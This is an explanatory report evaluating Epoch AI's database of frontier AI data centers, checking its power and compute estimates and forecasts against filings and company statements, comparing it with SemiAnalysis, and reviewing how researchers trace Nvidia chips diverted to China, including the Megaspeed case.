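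Coverage was about 15% when the database opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, and had reached 44% by September 2026, when Epoch AI listed 86 sites. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the computing capacity in the database rose from 2.5 million to 5.2 million H100e, partly because researchers had added sites. The increase in the database's total therefore overstates the industry's growth.

Epoch AI deliberately leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and adds planned ones only after construction has started. It prioritizes the largest sites, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. Data centers below 100 MW attract less news coverage, and there may be enough of them to hold a significant share of the world's AI computing. The listed sites are therefore a poor sample for estimating how computing is divided among countries or companies.

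### How well the power estimates have done

Epoch AI has obtained a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it calls its estimates for those two "near-perfect." Two cases are weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that came close only half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of getting both right. The only such comparison Epoch AI illustrates is for Google's Omaha site, where the permit figure covers two buildings and the published estimate supposedly covers one.

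In other cases, Epoch AI compared the cooling model's results with a different reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. The results were between 77% and 118% of these values. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors, so the range shows how well the model fits the sites used to tune it, and its results for a new site could be worse. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so both numbers in a comparison could be wrong. The methane researchers' blind tests avoid these problems.

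Epoch AI's broader claim, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, gives this range for an estimate of 500 MW:

500 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 357 MW

500 MW × 1.4 = 700 MW

One estimate in five should fall outside even this range. With 99 sites in the database, that would be about 20 of them.

SpaceX's S-1 filing makes it possible to check the chip model at Colossus 2. With Epoch AI's server overhead of 1.53, the 110,000 chips in the first cluster would need:

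110,000 × 1,200 W × 1.53 ≈ 202 MW of server power

The model's estimate of server power is within 4% of the 210 MW of "compute power" in the filing. Epoch AI believes that "compute power" means server power, but if it means all IT power, the model's estimate would be about 230 MW, which is 10% too high. For the larger site of June 2026, Epoch AI calculated 946 MW of IT power from the filing and estimated about 850 MW from cooling equipment. These figures also agree well, though Epoch AI had the filing's numbers when it compared them.

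The check at the first Colossus site is much weaker. The Federation of American Scientists guide reports that Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and describes this as consistent with a published capacity of 300 MW. A range that wide would have fit many other values. The 300 MW was also only the grid power xAI had requested, and the site had gas turbines too. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists 340 MW of IT power. The guide's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the check wasn't fully independent.

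The factor of 1.4 applies only to power, and estimates of computing capacity can be much further off. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate changed only from 199 to 197 MW (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*). Epoch AI had assumed that the site used only Huawei's 910C chips, but now thinks it has a mix of four types, including Nvidia's slower H20.

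### Stargate Abilene

OpenAI's site in Abilene has unusually good evidence. Epoch AI had six sources for its total facility power, some of them direct reports and others based on the cooling and chip models. They gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. For the eight buildings together, the choice makes a large difference:

8 × 139 MW = 1,112 MW

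8 × 147 MW = 1,176 MW

8 × 190 MW = 1,520 MW

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation. If the buildings shared their combined 1.2 GW equally, each would have 150 MW.

Oracle, which owns the chips, provided a better test in September 2026. On an earnings call, one of its executives said that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, with 618 MW:

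618 MW ÷ 6 = 103 MW of IT power per building

At a peak PUE of 1.4, Epoch AI's choice of 147 MW implies 105 MW, which is only 2% too high. The highest of the six sources would have implied 136 MW. Epoch AI chose well, but Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported 103 MW per building, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate an estimate from photographs alone would have been.

In April 2026, Oracle said that 200 MW was operating at Abilene, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gave 0.3 GW for the same buildings. The figures are consistent because 200 MW matches the IT power of two buildings and 0.3 GW matches their total facility power.

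### Microsoft Fairwater in Wisconsin

The largest known error in the cooling model occurred at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that the site has 172 fans, each 20 feet across. If the 1.5 GW covered all of them, the model had assigned each fan almost 9 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates 369 MW of IT power for the first building, or about 2 MW per fan. Misidentifying the cooling equipment could therefore overstate the building's power about fourfold, even with a correct fan count.

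The newer estimate fits other evidence better. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 369 MW of IT power means about 443 MW in total. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the site, identifies it from photographs as a 450 MW project that Microsoft was already building in Mount Pleasant. Both figures may come from Microsoft's statements, so they aren't necessarily independent. Epoch AI no longer lists its cooling model among the evidence for this site.

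Epoch AI caught the mistaken 1.5 GW estimate because it looked absurdly high for a building of that size. The same mistake might have gone unnoticed if it had produced an estimate of 600 MW.

The site's future size has changed too. In Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), the projection was 3.3 GW by late 2027, with a warning that it was more speculative than usual. The current entry projects 2,263 MW of IT power in May 2028:

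2,263 MW × 1.2 ≈ 2,716 MW of total facility power

That is about 18% less than the earlier projection. Comparing 3.3 GW directly with the new IT figure would overstate the reduction as 31%. Microsoft had also replaced its original design for part of the site with nine new buildings, so the first estimate may have been accurate for the plan at the time.

The comparison with Los Angeles was also flawed because it set the city's average power use in 2023 (2.4 GW) against the data center's capacity (3.3 GW). If the site drew the typical 60–80% of its capacity, it would use 2.0 to 2.6 GW, which might be less than Los Angeles.

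### The forecasts of November 2025

When the database opened on November 4, 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five American sites would probably reach 1 GW of total facility power in 2026. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported this correctly, but Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) took the figure to mean IT power. Abilene is behind schedule to reach 1 GW of total facility power, but it isn't expected to reach 1 GW of IT power at all. *Data Centers 2026* also noted that SemiAnalysis ranked the largest sites differently.

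The table compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's latest records for the five sites. The records give IT power, so the totals use a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene. They use both values where the choice of PUE changes the answer.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW of total power | When the record reaches 1 GW of total power | When it reaches 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
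| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 (910 MW × 1.2 = 1,092 MW) | October 2026 (estimate) |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 (946 MW × 1.4 = 1,324 MW) | By late November 2026 |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March 2026 ("borderline") | Not projected (636 MW × 1.4 = 890 MW) | Not projected |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | January 2027 at 1.4, July 2027 at 1.2 (projections) | July 2028 (projection) |
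| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (824 MW × 1.4 = 1,154 MW, estimate) | Not projected |

All five forecasts were too early. Even the New Carlisle forecast, published only about two months before the predicted date, was off by another two months. Epoch AI uses the earliest date at which it expects a site to reach a milestone, which may explain part of the error. The evidence is strongest at Abilene, where Oracle's September statement implies only about 865 MW of total facility power two months after the forecast date. At New Carlisle, the March date used to check the forecast is itself an estimate based on how long earlier buildings took.

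The forecast for Fayetteville was wrong about size as well as timing. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* shows four buildings in operation since June 2026 and no further growth. Two more buildings are under construction at the campus. Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft is the tenant, but if it is, the site could still pass 1 GW.

Prometheus missed its date by the widest margin of the sites that should eventually reach 1 GW. It had only 368 MW of IT power in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Epoch AI had removed six buildings from the entry a month earlier, but that explains only part of the shortfall, because the H100s it had attributed to five of them would need about 187 MW of IT power.

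In the same announcement, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. By late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked it first with 1.475 million. The size forecast was close, although the forecast date for reaching one gigawatt was off by four months.

### Checks on opening dates

Companies' own dates aren't always more reliable. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI could see only 350 MW of cooling at the time. SpaceX's filing supports the lower number, since it describes the first two clusters as having 210 and 220 MW of compute power. The cooling count also cast doubt on Epoch AI's February forecast.

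Epoch AI had estimated that four buildings at Abilene would be operating by April 1, 2026, but an Oracle post on April 22 implied that only two were. That day, according to its changelog, Epoch AI moved the date for the four buildings to late May and the date for the last two from July to November.

People also disagree about what counts as operational. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says, based on the company's announcement, that the first two Abilene buildings were running 12 months after vertical construction began in September 2024. Epoch AI dates only the first building to September 2025 and the second to three months later, because a satellite image still showed trucks and construction equipment around it. Epoch AI notes that some companies count from when a site first draws power, and others from when its computing clusters come online.

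Thermal images taken by drones can show which data-center buildings are operating. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that such images confirmed the first two Abilene buildings were operating while work continued on the third and fourth. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a reason to promote it, but its finding matches the order of construction that Epoch AI gives.

On August 31, 2026, an infrared drone video of Prometheus showed bright roof vents on four of six tent-like buildings (67%). At the power plant that serves them, turbines with 138.8 MW of the plant's 200 MW capacity were running (69%). Epoch AI concluded that the four buildings were operational. The two separate signs of activity nearly agree, which makes them much stronger evidence than a finished roof. But they show only that the buildings were running by that day, and the buildings could have started earlier.

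### Wrong owners and users

The published checks on power don't measure how often Epoch AI names the wrong company, but its update log shows that names change. In October 2026, Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner at a site in Ulanqab, China, from VNET, a data-center company, to ByteDance, and marked the new name as speculative.

Changing a site's presumed owner can also change its estimated computing capacity. In the same week, Epoch AI named Meta as the speculative owner and user of chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. It also cut the site's projected capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, replacing some of Nvidia's future Rubin chips in the projection with older B300s. If Meta turns out not to be the owner, the capacity estimate may need to change again.

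A data center's user can change without any visible sign in images. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. Epoch AI compared images from February and June and found no major changes apart from solar panels placed beside the data center. Epoch AI knew about the new user from the agreement.

### How to read one entry

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists current figures of 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e. A reader can check these figures in five steps.

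1. **Find out what kind of evidence the entry uses.** This one lists satellite images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reporting. It doesn't list the cooling model, which can't handle Amazon's standard buildings. The 77% to 118% range therefore doesn't apply here.

2. **Compare the date of the last image with the date of the last increase.** The latest high-resolution image is from June 3, 2026, but Epoch AI added Buildings 17 and 18 on October 19. Those buildings account for 127 MW that no image in the entry shows to be operating. Without them, the site has 910 MW. Old information can also make an entry too low. Oracle announced the fifth and sixth buildings at Abilene on September 10, but Epoch AI didn't add them until October 28. The entry now shows the September date, so anyone citing a figure should note the day they looked it up. They can also keep a copy of the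 data, which Epoch AI offers as a download.

3. **Check the assumptions against the rest of the timeline.** For Buildings 17 and 18, Epoch AI assumed that workers finished the roofs in late January 2026, then added five months for its usual delay and four more for unfinished equipment. But its own entry for February 9 says that roof work was still going on. The roofs were complete by June 3, so the same nine-month delay would give a date between November 2026 and March 2027. The projection for Buildings 19 to 32 has a similar problem. It starts from foundations that were supposedly visible in May 2026, while the June 3 entry says that there were none.

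4. **Convert the units.** The 910 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1,092 MW of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. A recent air permit supports that ratio, because it suggests 2.3 GW of total power for the expanded site, for which Epoch AI projects 1,925 MW of IT power.

5. **Put a range around the result.** For 910 MW, the factor of 1.4 gives 650 to 1,274 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside the range. The uncertainty about computing capacity is usually greater, but the first seven buildings at New Carlisle have better evidence than most. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana.

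## Choosing between commercial and nonprofit sources

Anyone who needs data on AI computing has to choose between a free source that others can check, such as Epoch AI, and a paid one that covers many more sites, such as SemiAnalysis. Both track the New Carlisle campus. Epoch AI publishes its timeline, image dates and reasoning for the site, while SemiAnalysis shows its figures only to customers.

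### Who sells the data and who gives it away

SemiAnalysis sells its data-center model to hyperscalers, chip and equipment makers, and investors. Customers get an Excel workbook, a dashboard, a year of quarterly updates and calls with the analysts. The firm gives prices only on request, and a newsletter subscription doesn't include the model. According to Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor*, most newsletter subscribers pay nothing and a minority pay $500 a year. The firm earns more from selling research and data to companies and funds. SemiAnalysis expected its total revenue to pass $100 million, up from $20 million a year earlier.

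Other sellers cover parts of the same market. Aterio sells records of individual data centers, and Epoch AI credits it with reporting Crusoe's Goodnight site. Data Center Richness recommends datacenterHawk in Dallas, dcByte in London and Synergy Research Group, along with the regular market updates from property advisers such as CBRE and JLL. Satellite companies sell the underlying images, and Epoch AI buys most of its high-resolution ones through SkyWatch, a marketplace for archive and newly ordered images.

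Anyone may download, republish and adapt Epoch AI's data for free, with credit, under the license described in its *Frontier Data Centers* (2025). Think tanks publish free studies of single sites, such as the Federation of American Scientists' satellite guide, funded by a GovAI research fellowship. Newsrooms also investigate individual sites, though many charge readers.

But Epoch AI sells information too. In *Work with our experts*, it offers to monitor data centers for clients, including sites that aren't in its public database, and to answer questions within 24 hours for clients on a retainer. It says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit back into its work.

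### Comparing the two main trackers

| | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 6,000 facilities, many of them not built for AI | 96 AI data centers, with under half of the world's AI computing |
| Speed | Quarterly updates, with calls in between | Updates at any time, sometimes weeks after the news |
| Published method | Types of evidence and main steps | Formulas, assumptions and some known errors |
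| Raw data | For customers | Free download |
| Corrections | Notes to customers | Public log with old and new figures |
| Can a stranger repeat the estimate? | No | Often, but not every step |

Epoch AI's update log, which had 404 entries by early November 2026, separates "buildout progress," when a site grows, from "revisions," when Epoch AI changes its estimate. The distinction matters for measuring growth because both can raise a site's total. The log rarely includes reasons for revisions. Epoch AI also keeps a written changelog that gives reasons, but it has far fewer entries.

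Outsiders have no such log for SemiAnalysis. An earlier version of its sales page advertised site-by-site tracking of more than 100 "neoclouds," companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The later version advertises more than 20. SemiAnalysis may have changed its definition or dropped some companies, and only customers could find out.

Even Epoch AI's estimates aren't fully repeatable. Some rely on conversations with unnamed experts, and the best images are copyrighted by companies such as Airbus. A reader can look at these images in Epoch AI's online viewer but would probably have to buy the originals to measure a fan. The Federation of American Scientists study is easier to repeat in this respect because it gives coordinates and dates for its images of the Ajman data center. Most of them come from Google Earth, where a reader can look them up for free.

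### Which site reached one gigawatt first?

In early 2026 the two trackers seemed to disagree about New Carlisle. Epoch AI had forecast in November 2025 that the Amazon campus would be the first to pass 1 GW, in January. According to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis ranked it only fourth in a video about the ten largest AI data centers. SemiAnalysis had also called xAI's Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in an article listed on the author page of its founder, Dylan Patel.

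SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagree partly over what counts as one site. SemiAnalysis ranked groups of campuses that can train a model together over fast network links. Its top two were Google's clusters around Omaha (including Council Bluffs, Iowa) and Columbus, Ohio. Epoch AI generally counts buildings as one site only if they are within about 10 km of each other.

The trackers also measure power differently. Epoch AI's forecast was for total facility power, while SemiAnalysis's model tracks IT power. At Amazon's assumed peak PUE of 1.2, a site with 833 MW of IT power reaches 1 GW of total facility power. Epoch AI's pages seem to use both measures. One summary gives New Carlisle "about 1.1 GW of power capacity," which matches 910 MW of IT power multiplied by 1.2. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, also from Epoch AI, lists the site at 1,037 MW, which is IT power at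 a later date.

Timing matters as well, because Epoch AI had published a forecast and SemiAnalysis was ranking sites around the turn of the year. Epoch AI's current record for New Carlisle shows how far along the campus was:

| Date | Buildings counted as operational | IT power | Total facility power (× 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 23, 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 478 MW |
| December 23, 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 751 MW |
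| March 23, 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 1,092 MW |
| October 19, 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW |

According to this record, New Carlisle was still about 250 MW short of a gigawatt in January, even in the unit that gives the higher figure. SemiAnalysis could therefore rank the site fourth without contradicting Epoch AI's later figures.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI may still disagree about the evidence. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google's Columbus sites had more than 1 GW of computing equipment, of which about 500 MW was for AI. If it ranked sites by all their equipment, Columbus belongs above New Carlisle on either tracker's figures. If it ranked them by AI equipment alone, it must have estimated less than about 500 MW for New Carlisle, where Epoch AI estimated 626 MW.

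Buildings 8 to 11 could explain that gap. Epoch AI counted them as operational from December 23 because their roofs had been finished for over seven months and their generators looked complete. Without them, the site had 398 MW. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* also ranks New Carlisle fourth, with about 420–500 MW and nearly 500,000 chips, which fits the first seven buildings. Different definitions and dates can explain most, perhaps all, of the disagreement, but ruling out a dispute about those four buildings would require SemiAnalysis's figures for each building.

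Which site was first therefore depends on the measure. Epoch AI's records put New Carlisle first by total facility power, in March 2026, followed by Colossus 2 in June. The order by IT power is uncertain because Epoch AI's October date for New Carlisle is based on a rule of thumb and an image from June. Colossus 2 had passed 1 GW by late November, so it was first if New Carlisle's last two buildings started in December or later. Google's Columbus cluster may have been earlier than both, if a group of campuses doing both AI and ordinary cloud work counts.

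Project names can add to the confusion. An Amazon engineer told Semafor that Project Rainier needed roughly a gigawatt, but Semafor's *AWS' massive multi-state AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* reports that Rainier is spread over several states, so his figure doesn't show that New Carlisle had a gigawatt.

### Conflicts of interest

Data-center research can be worth more to an investor who sees it early. SemiAnalysis (2025) predicted in a public article that growth at Amazon's cloud business would accelerate beyond 20% a year, partly because Amazon had "well over a gigawatt" of capacity in the final stages of construction for Anthropic. The firm had given its institutional subscribers the same thesis a month earlier. This is a legitimate way to sell research, but readers of the free article should assume that some investors have already acted on it.

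SemiAnalysis also sells to companies it assesses, including hyperscalers and chipmakers. Its founder, Dylan Patel, is both an analyst and an investor, according to Longport. Brown, in *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, calls him a hybrid of media, tech and investing. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel said that a large share of his 90 employees had come from hedge funds.

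SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* says that a qualified supervisory analyst reviews the firm's institutional research before publication, that the firm monitors and records communications with clients, and that it gives no buy or sell ratings or target prices. The review doesn't cover the newsletter, which is the part most people read. Even without a formal rating, a forecast that one company will gain sales and another will lose them can move a share price.

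Epoch AI depends mostly on one donor. The gifts with published amounts in Epoch AI's *Our funding* add up to about $50.1 million, of which $47.8 million came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy:

$47.8 million ÷ $50.1 million ≈ 96%

That includes $2.74 million in March 2026 for the public data-center tracker. The list omits gifts under $70,000, but these are unlikely to make much difference. A donor can shape the database without influencing any estimate, by deciding which projects get money.

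Epoch AI also has commercial ties. Its clients have included the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, and it has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, four of the five developers whose chip use it estimates. It also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It says gains from these stocks would give it more money in a world where its work matters most. That may be a sensible hedge, but its estimates could affect share prices in an industry it invests in. Its funding page sets out no rule on trading around publication.

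Epoch AI says that it doesn't lobby, discloses research sponsorship, and seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish. But TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that critics objected in January 2025 that Epoch AI had waited to reveal OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a math test for AI models. Its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu admitted that this was a mistake, according to Eulerpool's *Transparency in AI Research*.

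That case didn't involve data centers, and there is some evidence that Epoch AI's clients don't get favorable estimates. Epoch AI evaluated models for xAI in 2025, yet its images undercut Elon Musk's claim in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, though one example can't prove independence. Readers are better protected by being able to check many of Epoch AI's sources themselves, which they can't do with SemiAnalysis's model.

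### When satellite companies hold back images

Free trackers rely on commercial images for details such as fans, and the cost limits how often they can look. New Carlisle covers about 1,200 acres, or 4.9 km². At an illustrative $300 per square kilometer, one image would cost about $1,460. Buying one a month for 96 sites of that size would cost:

96 × 12 × $1,460 ≈ $1.7 million a year

Most sites are smaller and many images are cheaper, so the real cost would be lower.

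A supplier can also refuse to sell. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Planet Labs, which runs more than 200 satellites, delayed new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within about a week, it extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet said it wanted to keep hostile forces from using the images to target allied troops and civilians, and that no government had ordered the change.

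On April 5 Planet went further, this time at the US government's request, and indefinitely withheld images taken since March 9, though it still released some case by case. In Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy nonprofit, said the decision seemed more likely to limit public understanding than to affect the battlefield. Bill Greer, a co-founder of the nonprofit satellite service Common Space, told the BBC that a company can hardly treat such a request as voluntary when its largest customer also regulates it, according to Antena 3's *Orientul Mijlociu, „în beznă” după ce o firmă americană a restricționat imaginile*.

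SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East images. But by November the New York Times was reporting new US pressure on satellite companies, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026).

In the first months of the war, Vantor limited who could order new images of parts of the region or buy old ones, but told CBS News that it would keep supplying journalists. It has never given news outlets images of US or allied forces. A research group may therefore have less access than a reporter to images of the same building.

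The restrictions on satellite images matter for tracking AI because the Gulf states are building large data centers. However, the reported effects were on journalists and aid groups, and most of the sites Epoch AI tracks are in the United States. A two-week delay would make little difference to an analyst working out when a roof was built, but a three-month gap like the one from April to July could hide the installation of a building's cooling equipment. Analysts would still have the free Sentinel-2 images, and they might buy from Airbus instead of an American supplier. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, so paying for its model doesn't avoid the problem.

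### How the methane market differs

Methane monitoring also has paid and free sources. GHGSat, a Canadian company, operates its own satellites and sells measurements to energy companies and governments. Kayrros, a French company, sells analysis that draws heavily on public satellites, so another team can often examine the same raw data. Carbon Mapper, an American nonprofit, publishes the plumes it detects, but it depends on a commercial partner, Planet Labs, which built and operates the Tanager-1 satellite that supplies much of its data.

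Commercial teams that sell methane data have taken part in blind tests alongside academic teams, so buyers can judge their accuracy without seeing the confidential data. SemiAnalysis's customers lack this advantage because nobody has run a comparable test of data-center trackers.

### Which source to use

Officials making policy should normally start with Epoch AI, because companies and residents affected by a decision can examine and challenge the evidence. They should quote the date and error range with any figure. A paid model can help with the many sites that Epoch AI doesn't cover, but an agency will find its decision harder to defend if it can't publish the evidence.

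**Research.** Epoch AI's download is the better basis for a study that others need to repeat, if the researcher saves a dated copy. A license for SemiAnalysis's data may be worth the cost for work on smaller facilities. Before buying one, the researcher should confirm how much of the data the study can reproduce.

**Journalism.** A reporter can compare Epoch AI's entry for a data center with permits and free images, then ask the company and local officials about any mismatch. Epoch AI aims to answer reporters within a few hours, according to its *For press* page. SemiAnalysis's newsletter is a good source of leads, but a story that depends on its unpublished figures needs a second source.

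Investors have the strongest reason to pay for commercial data, because they need forecasts, information about delays and customer names for many sites at once, and everyone else can already see the free data. Before buying, a fund can ask SemiAnalysis for its old forecasts for Abilene and compare them with the 618 MW that Oracle later reported for six buildings.

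## Tracing AI chips diverted to China

Reporters and researchers use customs records, company registries, court files and similar sources to look for AI chips diverted to China. Estimates of Nvidia's sales and photographs of data centers may not show whether a chip sold legally in Malaysia later went to China.

The United States began requiring licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The stated aim was to keep the chips out of weapons development, intelligence work and surveillance, according to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). In October 2023 the government tightened the rules to cover slower versions that Nvidia had designed for China, such as the H800. Buying and selling the chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise them openly and public institutions name them in tenders.

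### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment records | Seller, buyer, product, declared value and destination | Whether the goods later moved on, and whether the description is true |
| National trade statistics | Unusual flows between two countries | Which companies and products were involved |
| Company registries | Legal owners and directors | Who supplies the money and makes the decisions |
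| Tenders | That a Chinese buyer ordered a restricted chip | When the chip entered China |
| Court files | Messages, orders and payments in one scheme | Whether the allegations are true, and what other schemes exist |
| Sellers' listings | That someone offers the chips for sale | Whether the stock is real |
| Site visits | What was in a place on one day | What happened before and after |
| Insiders | Events that leave no public record | Whether the account is accurate |

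Shipment records that list a Chinese destination come closest to direct proof. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a nonprofit research group, found six shipments of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates smuggling, found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These were worth only about $13.4 million, or roughly 430 chips at $31,000 each. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so it would have missed any that senders described as something else.

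National statistics cover far more goods, but in less detail. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building large data centers, so the increase doesn't show how much of the equipment, if any, was bound for China.

Tenders have a different weakness, since the chips in them may be old stock. In 2024 Reuters found that ten Chinese institutions had obtained restricted chips from 11 little-known retailers after the October 2023 rules. Reuters couldn't tell whether the retailers had bought the chips before the rules changed, according to Investor.bg's *Китай се е сдобил с наскоро ограничените за внос в страната чипове*, and Nvidia said the products had been widely available earlier. Sometimes the chip's model rules out old stock. A Blackwell chip in China can't be left over from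 legal imports, because Nvidia released Blackwell long after the controls began. C4ADS's tenders are more recent (July 2025 to January 2026), but they account for only 56 chips.

Court files contain private messages that reporters could not otherwise get, but they also describe deals that failed. In one case that Gerut describes, prosecutors say three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million, but a company's compliance checks stopped the sale. Adding up every order in the court files would therefore count many chips that never shipped.

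Sellers' listings are plentiful but unreliable. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, searched three Chinese online marketplaces for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual chips. Applying those averages to every listing gives:

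(57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) = 98,400 chips

Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings are probably fake. Two sellers could also be offering the same stock, and the largest deals probably never appear online.

Some insiders provide more evidence than others. One trader gave the New York Times evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 chips worth $103 million, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. The Information cited unnamed sources when it reported that the AI developer DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwell chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The DeepSeek claim may be true, but readers have much less evidence to check.

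Researchers had better evidence for tracing Western chips to Russia than they have for tracing AI chips to China, because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian weapons with the chips inside. Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has a similar reason to hand over hardware, and that Chinese citizens who help foreign researchers risk punishment.

### Megaspeed's purchases and owners

The largest case built mainly on trade and company records concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) traced more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion in total, that went to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, between June 2024 and June 2025. One record, dated June 27, 2024, lists servers with H800 chips flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, with a declared value of $25.4 million.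 If each chip cost $28,200, as Epoch AI assumes for that generation, the shipment held at most about 900 chips, because the declared value also covers the rest of the servers.

Most of the chips came from Aivres, a California company that makes servers. Its parent, the Chinese firm Inspur, has been on the Entity List since 2023, but Aivres isn't on the list and can buy Nvidia's chips freely. The records show a series of sales from one company to another, with Malaysia declared as the destination.

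The Times also looked into who owns Megaspeed, because its purchases would have been illegal if it were still a Chinese subsidiary. The company began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road split off its Singapore operation. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government. On paper, Megaspeed now belongs to a shell company owned by a Singaporean director based in Shanghai. Reporters couldn't establish where Megaspeed got the billions it spent. C4ADS later concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. C4ADS had helped the Times with its ownership research, so its conclusion isn't fully independent confirmation.

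Reporters also visited the company's addresses. They found a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign at Speedmatrix's registered address, and two employees at the Singapore office. A cloud company's servers are elsewhere, so a quiet office is weak evidence. A human resources manager gave more useful information, saying that most of the clients were Chinese.

American officials inspected a Malaysian data center in September 2024 and found Megaspeed's Nvidia equipment still in boxes, three people told the Times. The officials worried that someone might later ship it elsewhere, and suspected that some chips had gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. The inspection came within about three months of the first shipments the Times traced. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about that length between sale and operation, so the boxed servers could have been normal.

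Nvidia replied that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated by a company based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia said its staff had visited the sites several times, most recently that week, and had found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

But Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, four months before the article. It did so a month after American investigators asked for its records, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The listing doesn't show that Nvidia had found diversion, but it probably explains why Megaspeed's shipments had stopped by late July. The Times saw that stop in the trade records, and Nvidia had not explained it.

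### The gap of 50,000 chips

In December 2025 Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia had seen. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites, according to the passages quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026):

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports

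The import total is more than twice the one in the Times because Bloomberg covered more of Megaspeed's affiliates and a longer period. The gap has several possible innocent explanations:

- Nvidia may not have visited every site, or may have counted before the last shipments arrived.
- Some servers may have been in storage, under repair or on the way to a data center.
- Megaspeed may have legally sold some of them to a buyer outside China.
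- The import records may count the same hardware twice if it entered one country and then another.

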